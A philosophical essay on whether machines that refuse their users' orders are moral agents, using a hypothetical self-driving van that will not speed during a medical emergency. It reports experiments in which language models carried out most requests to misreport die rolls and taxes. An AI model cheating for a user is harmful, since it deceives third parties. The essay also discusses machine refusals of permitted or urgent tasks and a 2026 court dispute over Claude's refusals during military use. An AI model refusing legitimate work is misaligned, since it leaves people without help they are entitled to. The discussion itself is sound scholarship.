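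For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is morally good if all its actions respect a chosen threshold and evil if any of them violates it. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the threshold. An adaptable van that refused to speed on the hospital night would be good if the threshold were "never exceed the limit" and evil if it were "never delay a patient". Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the definition does not specify who.

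They also separate morality from responsibility. On their account, a machine can be a source of good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. A designer therefore cannot use the van's moral agency to shift blame onto it, and the van's being "evil" does not imply that its designer was at fault.

List asks more of an agent but still does not require consciousness. He holds that a system has free will if it pursues goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, it has alternatives to choose from, and those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. Such a system can still follow physical laws. A person's brain may follow them exactly, yet we explain her vote by her opinions and not by the firing of each neuron. If the best explanation of a machine likewise treats it as choosing between options, List thinks it does not matter that its software is deterministic.

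This does not make every device an agent. List does not ascribe free will to a thermostat. One could say it "chooses" to switch on the heating because it "believes" the room is too cold, but a mechanical explanation is simpler and just as good. He says the same of a chess computer. The van's planner is in the same category, since anyone who knows the posted limit can predict its speed without mentioning beliefs.

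The voice assistant is a better candidate, because tracing every calculation is not a practical way to explain its replies. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes a study of two agents powered by large language models, which the philosopher Frank Martela concluded met all three conditions for free will. The evidence about such models is mixed. Some researchers have found that they form internal maps of places and dates, while others point out that a model may contradict itself when someone rewords a question, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs.

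List treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, because a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought. An assistant without that capacity might therefore choose to refuse a passenger while its designer remained answerable for the refusal. His account is also awkward for designers who want explainable machines. People find explanations in terms of goals and beliefs easiest to follow, so building a machine to fit such explanations also makes it more like an agent.

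Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, gives a reason to keep consciousness in the definition. He argues that praise and blame make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame. The van will not feel guilty if its owner blames it. This argument is strong against blaming machines but weaker against Floridi and Sanders, who never proposed blaming them.

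### Police officers, speed bumps and partners

Bruno Latour went further and denied that people and things differ fundamentally as agents. As Brey explains the argument, a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same rule about driving slowly near houses. On this view, people also never act alone. When a flashing dashboard light prompts a driver to fasten her seat belt, the driver, the car, its engineers and the police who check all produce the act together, and calling it her act only focuses on one member of the network.

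On this view, the refusal on the hospital night comes from a network that includes the van, the manufacturer, the authority that set the limit and perhaps the owner who bought it. The designer is still part of this network, but the view gives no reason to single him out. Verbeek follows Latour in speaking of the morality of things but rejects the symmetry between things and people.

Brey objects that we can reason with people but can only build, alter or remove a speed bump. On the hospital night, the owner could tell a police officer that her husband was dying, and the officer might wave her through or even escort her, but in the van she has nobody to tell. A designer who replaces the officer with software removes the person who would have listened, so he has to think about emergencies in advance. The difference between people and things that Latour plays down is therefore a reason to expect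 more of designers.

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, takes the middle position that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. Unlike a rock, a computer exists because somebody intended it to do something, and that intention continues to shape what people do with it, but the computer has no intentions of its own. In earlier work that Brey discusses, Johnson and her co-author Powers called artefacts agents but still held the people who put the intentions there responsible, above all the designers. A speed bump, unlike a pothole, slows cars because somebody meant it to. The van's speed rule is also intentional, so on either version of her view its designer takes part in every refusal.

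The philosopher Sven Nyholm describes machines as partners in a collaboration that people start, supervise and manage. List, who quotes him, replies that a machine may exercise agency while it is working even if it lies dormant between orders, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coast for long periods and responds to threats nobody listed in advance. Collaboration still describes an ordinary delivery well, since the owner names the destination and watches the van's progress. It fits the refusal less well, because the owner started the trip but has no control over the speed rule. If responsibility belongs to whoever manages the machine, then the manufacturer is responsible for this part of the trip, especially if it can change the rule remotely.

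Brey proposes calling anything that helps produce a moral outcome a *moral factor*. A factor can be positive or negative, judged by some moral principle, and intentional or accidental. The speed rule is an intentional positive factor in pedestrians' safety and a negative, presumably accidental, factor in the husband's survival. Brey allows that some machines may one day deliberate about right and wrong, and suggests calling them "quasi-moral agents". He assigns responsibility only to people, and sees the study of moral factors as a way to work out how much each person bears.

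His terms suit the van better than the language of agency because they describe what the rule contributes without suggesting that the van meant anything. But the word "accidental" should not excuse a designer who could have foreseen the delay.

### Whether the word "agent" lets designers escape

Joanna Bryson, who writes on AI ethics, has warned that treating machines as agents may shift blame from designers to the supposed autonomy of an algorithm. For example, the manufacturer of the van might tell the owner that "the vehicle made a safety decision", as if the company had no part in it. Czyszczoń reports that Bryson compares AI systems to cars and computers, which can be very complicated without being moral persons.

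The usual reply is that a machine can be an agent without being morally responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders define agency and responsibility separately, and List says responsibility requires moral thought as well as free will. Moor would hold robots only *causally* responsible, so if one behaved badly, people would find the fault and repair it. He sees no need to punish a machine that engineers can reprogram.

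Even if the van were a full moral agent, its designer would still bear some responsibility, because one party can gain responsibility without another losing it. Suppose a company orders a human driver to keep to 60 whatever happens, and he obeys while his passenger dies. The driver is a full moral agent and may deserve blame for obeying, but the company is still responsible for its order. The designer might, however, share with the van the blame for decisions he could neither foresee nor control. In such cases philosophers fear a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the conditions of being responsible.

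This answers the argument that designers should escape responsibility if machines are agents. It does not fully answer Bryson, who warns about what people will conclude in practice. For example, a customer who hears that the van "decided" may never ask who wrote the rule.

### The case against building moral machines

Technology ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that people who want to build artificial moral agents should first have to justify doing so. They examined the reasons commonly given, such as preventing harm, winning public trust and stopping people from using machines immorally, and found none of them good enough. They concluded that companies should not develop such machines for sale until someone offers better reasons.

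The philosopher Vincent Müller is even more sceptical in an essay published by AI4Europe (2021). He compares a car that brakes when a person is standing in the road with a toaster that heats when someone presses the button and the sensor is not too hot. Both follow a rule of the form "if H is 1 and M is 0, set B to 1". People see an obligation in the car's rule only because they put it into words. Müller concludes that the makers have obligations but the machine does not. The comparison fits the van's planner, but it is less persuasive for a future machine that could revise its rule in response to an objection.

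In a 2021 reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan argued that there are strong reasons to continue developing artificial moral agents responsibly, and that the debate should focus on which kinds of machine people use, for what purposes and in what settings. Moor had earlier given an example that fits this approach. He wrote that the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina was so incompetent that a robot might have distributed aid more fairly. He added that people should keep some decisions, such as what to have for dinner, for themselves even if a robot is competent to make them.

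By this standard, the van does not need moral agency for most of what it refuses. A rule about crate size stops some cruelty without the machine reasoning morally. The case for giving the van judgment is stronger on the hospital night, when a fixed rule gives a bad result, but a written exception for emergencies or a call to a human operator might work as well. A manufacturer that wanted to give the van judgment instead would have to show that judgment saved more lives than these simpler measures, and would remain responsible for that choice.

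## What refusal does to the user's moral agency

Whether or not the van is a moral agent, its owner is one, and its refusals may change how we should judge her. Suppose she and her teenage son each drive it through a village at the limit of 60. She has no wish to go faster. He has just ordered it to do 90, and it refused. The two trips look the same to a bystander, and neither driver could have broken the limit. Does either of them deserve credit for keeping to it?

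### The freedom to do wrong

People who say "I had no choice" to escape blame are relying on the *principle of alternative possibilities*, which holds that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) explains, the principle covers praise as well as blame. For example, we may be less inclined to praise a generous person if we learn that he gives things away out of compulsion. By the same reasoning, neither the owner nor her son earns any praise for driving at 60.

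The bioethicist John Harris defends a view of this kind in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), which discusses proposals to make people behave better with drugs or genetic changes. He borrows a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that goodness cannot be a choice without the freedom to fall, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He doesn't object to making an act wrong and giving people moral, legal and prudential reasons not to do it, but he worries about making it impossible. The van's speed rule does this by leaving the owner no way to drive fast, whereas a posted speed limit gives her reasons to drive slowly.

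Digital locks stop people from using music, films or software in ways the seller has not permitted. In *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue*, the legal scholar Ian Kerr (2010) argues that using such locks everywhere could undermine the cultivation of moral virtue. AcaWiki's page on the paper lists some of his physical examples, including a golf cart that cuts out when someone drives it towards the green. A golfer who has only ever used such carts may never learn to care about the grass. Similarly, if the son learns to drive in the van, he will keep to the speed limit thousands of times without ever deciding to, which may not prepare him to keep to it when he borrows the neighbour's car.

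Kerr's worry depends on how common the locks are. If one van refuses but other cars don't, the son still gets plenty of practice at restraining himself. But *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* (Lucy, 2024) suggests that regulation is moving from law towards technological management, so the son's children might get less practice.

A third concern is about motives. Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, contrasts control by technology with a community whose citizens do the right thing for the right reason. According to SCL's *Regulating Technologies*, a report of one of Brownsword's lectures, people's motives become more prudential and less moral as design leaves them less choice. Ordinary penalties also have this effect on motives, since a driver who slows down for a speed camera is usually thinking of the fine. The van goes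 further, because the son needs no motive for driving at 60. If every vehicle were like it, nobody could show concern for pedestrians by keeping to the limit.

### An intervener who never acts

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that the principle of alternative possibilities is false. He imagines a man, Black, who wants another man, Jones, to do a certain thing. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would force him to do it, perhaps by threats, hypnosis or tampering with his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never acts.

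Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt argues that this is because Black's presence played no part in what Jones did. When people had no choice, we excuse them because the lack of choice made them act.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who favour moral enhancement, turned this argument against Harris. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) describes a mechanism in someone's brain that would make her decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. If she decides rightly by herself, the mechanism stays idle and she acts for the same reasons as anyone else. Persson and Savulescu see no reason to praise her less.

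In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) had already applied the idea to a whole society. They imagine a computer, the God Machine, that monitors everybody's mental states. When someone is about to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes his mind or makes him forget the plan, without his noticing. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft because, they argue, interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it.

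Harris (2016) replied in *Moral Blindness* with examples of people who lose a freedom without noticing. If someone secretly cancelled your passport, you would no longer be free to travel, even if you never went near an airport. Harris also describes seriously ill people who keep enough painkillers to end their lives if they ever need to. If the God Machine swapped the painkillers for sugar pills, these people would have lost something even if they died without trying to use them.

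The examples convincingly show a loss of freedom. In *Enharrisment*, Persson and Savulescu accept that the God Machine undermines freedom, but argue that we must balance freedom against other values, such as well-being. Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that, on the republican view of freedom, a machine that steps in only against immoral choices can still make people unfree.

But Harris's examples do not show that people lose credit along with freedom. Suppose a woman gives up a holiday in Rome to nurse her father, not knowing that her passport has been cancelled. She deserves as much praise as she would if it were valid.

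Philosophers still disagree about whether Frankfurt refuted the principle. One objection is that Jones keeps a small alternative, since he could have begun to decide the other way and so prompted Black to act. In *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Uzquiano gives Frankfurt's answer that this alternative comes before any decision and has no moral significance of its own. In *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, Alvarez objects that these cases need a mechanism that could cause someone to perform an action he cannot avoid, which she thinks contradicts what it means to act. Her objection does not apply to the van, which stops its owner from doing things but never makes her do anything.

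### What the van blocks

The van resembles these imaginary interveners in some ways, but it works differently.

| | Black | God Machine | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would change | Jones's decision | The wrongdoer's decision | The van's own speed, route or cargo |
| When it steps in | Jones is about to decide against Black's wishes | Someone is about to do grave wrong | An order breaks the norm set |
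| Whether the person knows | Not unless Black has to act | No | Usually |

The van's refusal stops the son from racing through the village, but he still wants to do it. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* makes the general point that someone whose freedom of action is restricted may keep his immoral motives and be unable to act on them. If the son expected the van to obey, we can blame him for giving the order, much as we would blame a man who aimed a gun at somebody and pulled the trigger without knowing it was empty.

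This difference also makes it easier to give the owner credit. She cannot drive at 90, but she could order the van to, and she doesn't. Giving an order is a deliberate act, so she has a real alternative and not just a flicker of one. Even someone who accepts the principle of alternative possibilities can praise her for the orders she gives, though not for the van's speed.

Her knowledge of the rule complicates this. Once she has learned that the van will refuse, she has no reason to order 90, and that may be the only reason she doesn't. Harris compares the mechanism in the brain to a locked room, which the person inside is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone who decides to stay without knowing that the door is locked still stays freely, because the lock plays no part in her thinking. Their reply does not cover the van's owner, who knows that the van will refuse.

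Another of Frankfurt's cases is closer to the van owner's. A man has already decided to do something for his own reasons when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. He would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision, and Frankfurt considers him fully responsible. The owner is in a similar position if she decided years ago to drive slowly through villages and still acts on that decision. If she bought the van partly because it could not speed, she deserves some credit for that as well.

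Frankfurt admits that it would be very difficult for anyone to know which motive moved the man. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* raises the related problem that people under such a machine seem unable to give warranted praise, to themselves or others, for not committing terrible acts. The owner might likewise wonder whether she is a careful driver or the van is just preventing her from driving carelessly. She could find out by borrowing an ordinary car, if ordinary cars still exist.

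Persson and Savulescu's defence of the God Machine applies only partly to the van. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they argued that having no victims of serious crime would outweigh any loss of freedom. This is a strong reason to stop a murder but a weaker one to keep vans out of a few streets after dark, where the harm is mostly annoyance. By their standard, a designer should use hard constraints only against the gravest wrongs and leave lesser ones to the user's conscience. The speed rule is hard to classify, since speeding through a crowded village can kill, but a little speeding on an empty road usually harms nobody.

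### When breaking the norm is right

So far the van has only stopped people from doing wrong. But suppose it would be right to drive at 90 on the hospital night, as many people would think, since the road is empty and a man may die. The van then takes away the owner's freedom to do right. Frankfurt's argument does not help the designer here, because Jones stays responsible only as long as Black does not intervene, and the van does intervene. The argument that there will be no victims also fails, since the man may die because the van refused.

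The owner has little to reproach herself for. Harris describes being good as choosing what is best, all things considered, on the basis of evidence and argument. The owner has done this, and the van has only stopped her choice from having any effect. Very plausibly, nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and Persson and Savulescu say their view is compatible with this. She therefore has no duty to reach the hospital in 12 minutes, though she must still do what she can, such as calling an ambulance. Any blame for the missing exception belongs to someone who could have written it.

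An override would let the user act on her judgment. It would also satisfy Harris on ordinary days, because she could speed through the village and would be choosing not to. But her son could use the same override, so pedestrians would lose their guarantee.

Whether the override saves lives overall depends on how dangerous each drive is and how common joyrides are relative to genuine emergencies, as a rough calculation shows. In the earlier example, arriving after 12 minutes instead of 18 raised the husband's chance of survival from 70% to 80%, so each genuine use of the override saves a tenth of a life on average. Suppose every drive at 90, whatever its purpose, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing somebody. The override then saves more lives than it takes if there are fewer than about 1,000 joyrides for each genuine emergency. If joyriders prefer busy villages and the risk there is 1 in 500,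 the limit falls to about 50. A designer could estimate these numbers from trials. The people killed might be pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, which the calculation leaves out, and some people would reject the override for that reason alone.

An override can be designed to reduce misuse. Under Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme, the user must understand that she is breaking a norm and accept liability. The van could ask the owner which rule she wants to break and why, record her answer, and lift the limit for one trip. She would have to answer for a false statement later, and the designer would not have to list every emergency in advance.

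An override also burdens honest users. A frightened woman has to weigh her husband's life against a stranger's while the van waits for her answer. If she decides against speeding and he dies, she may blame herself, which she would have less reason to do if the van had left her no choice. This objection does not seem decisive, though, since drivers of ordinary cars already face the same decision.

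### What people ask obedient machines to do

The case for overrides assumes that people who have to state what they want will mostly behave well. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested something close to this assumption in 13 experiments. In the first, 597 people each saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a simple program to report for them, by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

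| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing training data | About 50% |
| By setting the dial | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating easier because it lets people profit from a lie without stating it explicitly. The figure for the dial should be treated with some caution, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest and people who set it at random would have chosen that one about 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the team looked at the size of the reported rolls.

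These results give Harris some support, since nearly everyone who was free to cheat in person stayed honest. The stakes were tiny, though, and people tend to be more honest in this version of the task, where the roll appears on a screen, than when they roll a die in private. The results also show that an obedient machine can affect its user's conduct. A van with a "fastest possible" setting would work much like the dial, because the son could get it to speed through the village without saying he wanted to break the limit. An override that made him name the rule would be more like writing out the instructions, which kept more people honest.

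The team then compared human and machine agents. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 others received them and earned money for following them. The team also gave the instructions to language models. The writers said they had asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In another experiment, people had to declare their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and they asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from humans.

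Human and machine agents differed much more in how they responded than in the instructions they received. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die task and about 60% in the tax task.

Köbis and colleagues also tried three warnings on four models. One said that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, one said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and one prohibited misreporting outright. They placed each warning either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. In the die task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with all six combinations of warning and placement. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 still mostly complied with requests to cheat unless the outright prohibition came at the end of the request. That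 combination also worked best in the tax task.

All four models are old by late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The warnings also differ from the van's speed rule, because a model can be given a prohibition and still violate it, whereas the van's planner excludes the forbidden action from its options. The results on human conduct should remain relevant longer, because the first two experiments used only simple programs.

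Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a game where a whole group shares a risk. The kind of task and how people give their instructions may therefore matter more than whether a machine is involved. In Köbis and colleagues' later experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time. The team suggests always giving people that option.

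### Questions, refusals and approval

A machine can also influence its user's norms by what it says before it acts. Suppose the owner tells the van to park near the shrine, and its voice assistant asks whether she means on the graves or across the fire exit. The question implies that the van would do either. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) cites experiments by the roboticists Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams as evidence that a robot can weaken people's moral norms just by asking a clarifying question that implies it is willing to break them.

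A blunt refusal has a different drawback. The same paper cites research in which people liked an impolite robot less, or found it too harsh, even when it was enforcing a moral norm. A designer therefore has to word refusals carefully. The owner may resent a refusal that is too rude, but if the van politely asks which norm she would like it to break, she may start to take the norm less seriously.

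Jackson and Williams's results concern what a robot's question implies. They leave open whether people read a machine's plain obedience as moral approval. This matters more for a machine that sometimes refuses than for one that always obeys. Nobody would think an ordinary van approves of its cargo, but the owner of a van that refuses some cargoes might assume the rest are morally acceptable.

She would be partly right. In the earlier fleet example, 100 of 10,000 requests broke the norm set, and the software accepted 5 of these along with 9,702 acceptable requests. An accepted request therefore had about a 1 in 1,900 chance of breaking a norm, compared with 1 in 100 before the software checked it. If the owner is unsure whether a crate is too small for the animals inside, the van's acceptance is good evidence that the crate meets the manufacturer's rule. But if the van accepts a load of televisions,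 that is no evidence that they are not stolen, because the van would have carried them either way.

Researchers could test whether people mistake a machine's compliance for approval by giving two groups the same dubious delivery to make. One group would use a van that refuses certain other cargoes, and the other a van that obeys every order. If the first group later judged the delivery less harshly, the refusals would have weakened people's norms about things the van's rules don't cover. The manufacturer could reduce the risk by having the screen display "not on the forbidden list" instead of "cargo approved".

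## Whose norms the machine should enforce

Step 5 of the argument for the designer's responsibility is that designers choose the norms the software enforces. This is true by definition if "designer" means whoever makes that choice. The claim is informative only if "designer" refers to a specific party, most obviously the manufacturer. But a manufacturer can answer that it merely built in the norms that the law required or that its customers or the local public wanted.

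Suppose the van's manufacturer sells the same model in two countries. In the owner's country, residents keep vehicles away from their shrine after dark, and most people dislike seeing animals in small crates. In the other country, shrines stand beside roads that are busy all night, and every market normally keeps animals in small crates. A van that enforced the owner's norms would seem broken to people in the other country, but a van without them would offend many people in the owner's country.

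### How far people disagree

The largest survey on the ethics of self-driving cars was done before driverless taxis were common, so people were judging machines they had not encountered. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website where visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car about to crash should spare. Each session had 13 of these dilemmas. The groups differed in size, age, sex and other features, such as whether they were crossing the road legally. The team collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

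Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The young were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than the old. The team then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- a Western cluster of North America and many European countries;
- an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia;
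- a Southern cluster of Latin American countries, France and some places with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also favoured people over pets less strongly than others did. People from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

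The clusters differ mainly in how much weight they give to preferences they share. A manufacturer cannot ignore these differences, because its software has to choose an action when two values conflict.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge several of the survey's serious limits. Visitors to the website chose whether to take part, so they may not represent their countries. Every dilemma specified exactly who would die, information no real car could have. Visitors who thought the car should choose by lot could not say so. For the van, the main problem is that the survey covered whom a car should hit but not when it should refuse its user. The answers show that people rank lives differently, but they provide no evidence about shrines or crates.

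A voice assistant's language model may also pick up from its training data a ranking of values that nobody chose. The management scholar Jackson Lu and his co-authors reported in 2025 that two models, one American and one Chinese, gave answers with a more collective outlook in Chinese than in English. The van's assistant might judge the same request differently depending on the passenger's language. Ariba Khan and her co-authors warned in the same year that small changes in how researchers present the questions can alter the results of such studies. So a manufacturer may find it hard even to learn whose values its assistant reflects.

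### A minimum common to all cultures

The manufacturer could build in only norms that people everywhere accept, so that nobody could complain that a foreign company had imposed its customs on them. Awad and colleagues suggest that the three strongest preferences could serve as building blocks for a discussion of universal machine ethics.

Norms that everyone accepts tend to be too general to settle hard cases. People in both of the van's markets agree that it should protect human life, but that norm doesn't determine whether it should protect the husband or the pedestrians on the hospital night. Dignum expects people who put pleasure first to favour a car that protects its passenger, and people who put kindness first to favour one that protects pedestrians.

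Agreement also does not make a norm right. Respondents showed a weaker but clear tendency to spare athletes rather than overweight people and executives rather than homeless people. A manufacturer that copied every widespread preference would have to copy these too.

If a machine enforces only the norms that people share, its manufacturer has few norms to build in but a lot of interpreting to do. The manufacturer must decide how much agreement is enough, and whether "protect human life" means keeping to a speed limit of 60 or exceeding it to reach the hospital sooner.

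### Local law

The van could instead look up the local law and enforce that. A legislature has an authority that no company has. Its rules are public, they apply to every manufacturer, and citizens can vote against the people who made them. The van could enforce the speed limit in both countries, and it would carry small crates wherever they are legal.

Some laws are unjust. If a government banned members of a minority from travelling after dark, a self-driving van that enforced all local laws would refuse to take them home. Most people would want the manufacturer to leave that rule out. However, a manufacturer that chooses which laws to enforce can no longer say that it is only following the law.

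Even good laws rarely specify what a machine must refuse to do, so two robotaxi companies can treat the same speed limit differently. The legislature sets the limit, and the manufacturer decides whether the software makes it a hard constraint, allows it to be overridden, or only sounds a chime when the car exceeds it.

### The deployer's choice

A deployer usually knows more than the manufacturer about where and how people will use the machine. A courier firm near the shrine could switch the closed zone on, for example, and one in the other country could switch it off. But a deployer may also switch off norms that protect other people. A courier firm paid per parcel has a reason to raise the speed limit, and the pedestrians put at risk are not its customers. Manufacturers therefore tend to let deployers change some norms and lock the rest.

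OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for language models, ranks instructions by who gives them. The company's own rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. Developers and users can change many default behaviours but cannot override the top-level rules.

Anthropic's constitution for its language model, Claude, has a similar order. It names a few things Claude should never do for anyone, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Companies that deploy Claude can loosen or tighten many defaults and decide how much of that freedom to pass on to users. But they cannot stop Claude from telling users when it won't help with something, or from giving basic safety information when a life is at risk. With a similar clause in the van's rules, its owner's employer could lock the speed but not hide the ambulance number.

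Both companies wrote these rules on their own authority as owners of the models, and customers accept them by contract. A deployer that changes a default becomes the designer of that norm. The AI company remains the designer of the norms deployers cannot change, and it alone decides which norms those are.

### When the deployer is a government

A powerful deployer can reject this arrangement, as the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did in its dispute with Anthropic. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) traces the dispute to negotiations over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms excluded using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose and would not accept a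 private vendor's limits on its operations. According to the court ruling reprinted in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic maintained that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role. Its objection therefore concerned the model's reliability as well as the morality of the uses.

The government did more than look for another supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that, on 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

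Two courts then reached opposite results under different statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she held the department was free to choose its AI vendor, but that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models already deployed in national security systems.

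In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's separate exclusion of Anthropic. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the statute in the Washington case covers risks from "any person". The majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment.

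The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the question turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

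The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request.

The dispute involves two kinds of norm, contract terms and trained refusals. The department could break a contract term, like a speed limit, and argue about it afterwards, whereas a trained refusal, like the van's speed rule, takes effect at once, possibly in the middle of an operation. The appeals court focused mainly on refusals, and it gave step 5 some legal support by treating restrictions in a model's training as something the company does.

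Thayer (2026), writing for an advocacy group in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a reasonable case for the deployer's side, complaining of the uncertainty that arises when the vendor of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. An army cannot plan around refusals it cannot predict. But a standard of "any lawful purpose" is difficult to apply to a government, which has unusual power over what counts as lawful. A courier firm that wants its vehicles to drive at 90 must first persuade a legislature to change the law, while a defence department may only need its own lawyers to agree that a use is already legal.

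Neither court decided who should set Claude's norms or ordered Anthropic to change them, and both left the department free to buy from another company. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. If the government had used such a power to dictate what Claude refuses, it would have become the designer of those norms.

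### The user's choice

The philosopher Jason Millar argues that the user should decide. He draws on medicine, where a relative may act as a *proxy* for a patient who cannot speak. A good proxy chooses what the patient would have wanted, even if the proxy or the doctor would prefer otherwise. Millar holds that some devices are also proxies, because their settings determine how moral questions are resolved on somebody's behalf. An implanted defibrillator, for example, will restart the heart of a dying patient who no longer wants that, unless someone switches it off.

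Millar imagines that Steve's self-driving car is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child falls in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. If the manufacturer has programmed the car always to save its passenger, the car is acting as the manufacturer's proxy. Steve might think he ought to risk his life for a child. Millar considers it paternalistic to leave Steve out of the decision, even if the program matches his wishes. He wants designers to offer such choices as settings.

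The argument is strong where the user bears the risk, as the patient with the defibrillator does. It is weaker in the tunnel case, because the child's life is also at stake and the child has not been consulted. It is weaker still for the speed rule, which mostly protects people outside the van.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, turn the idea into a device. Their knob has three settings: altruistic, which favours other people; impartial, which gives everyone equal weight; and egoistic, which favours the passenger. They add a version that turns continuously and can deal with uncertain outcomes. Let w be the weight the passenger gives to her own life and 1 − w the weight she gives to another person's. If swerving would kill her with probability p, and staying on course would kill the other person with probability q, the car stays on course when

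$$w\,p > (1-w)\,q, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{w}{1-w} > \frac{q}{p}$$

With w at 0.6, she counts her own life as worth 1.5 times the other person's. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, then q/p is 1.8 and the car swerves. If q falls to 0.7, the ratio is 1.4 and the car stays on course, although an impartial car would still swerve.

Contissa and colleagues give a legal reason for preferring the knob to a setting fixed at the factory. A human driver who stays on course to save his own life can often plead necessity, a defence for people who do harm to escape serious danger. A programmer who makes that choice months earlier is in no danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence covers him. A passenger who sets the knob to protect herself may be able to plead necessity, though she might still have to pay compensation and a higher insurance premium.

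They also see the danger of extreme settings. With w at 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. They think each legal system should limit such selfishness, and that a manufacturer whose knob allows illegal settings should be liable along with the passenger. The manufacturer still determines the range of settings, even when the user picks one.

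The knob is for unavoidable crashes, but the same comparison could govern the van's speed. On the earlier figures for the hospital night, p is 1 in 10 and q is 1 in 10,000, so q/p is one thousandth, and an impartial or even quite altruistic van would speed. For the teenage son on a joyride, p is zero because nobody in the van is in danger, and only a completely selfish setting would let him do 90. This is better than the fixed rule in either case, but it works only if the van can distinguish a medical emergency from a joyride.

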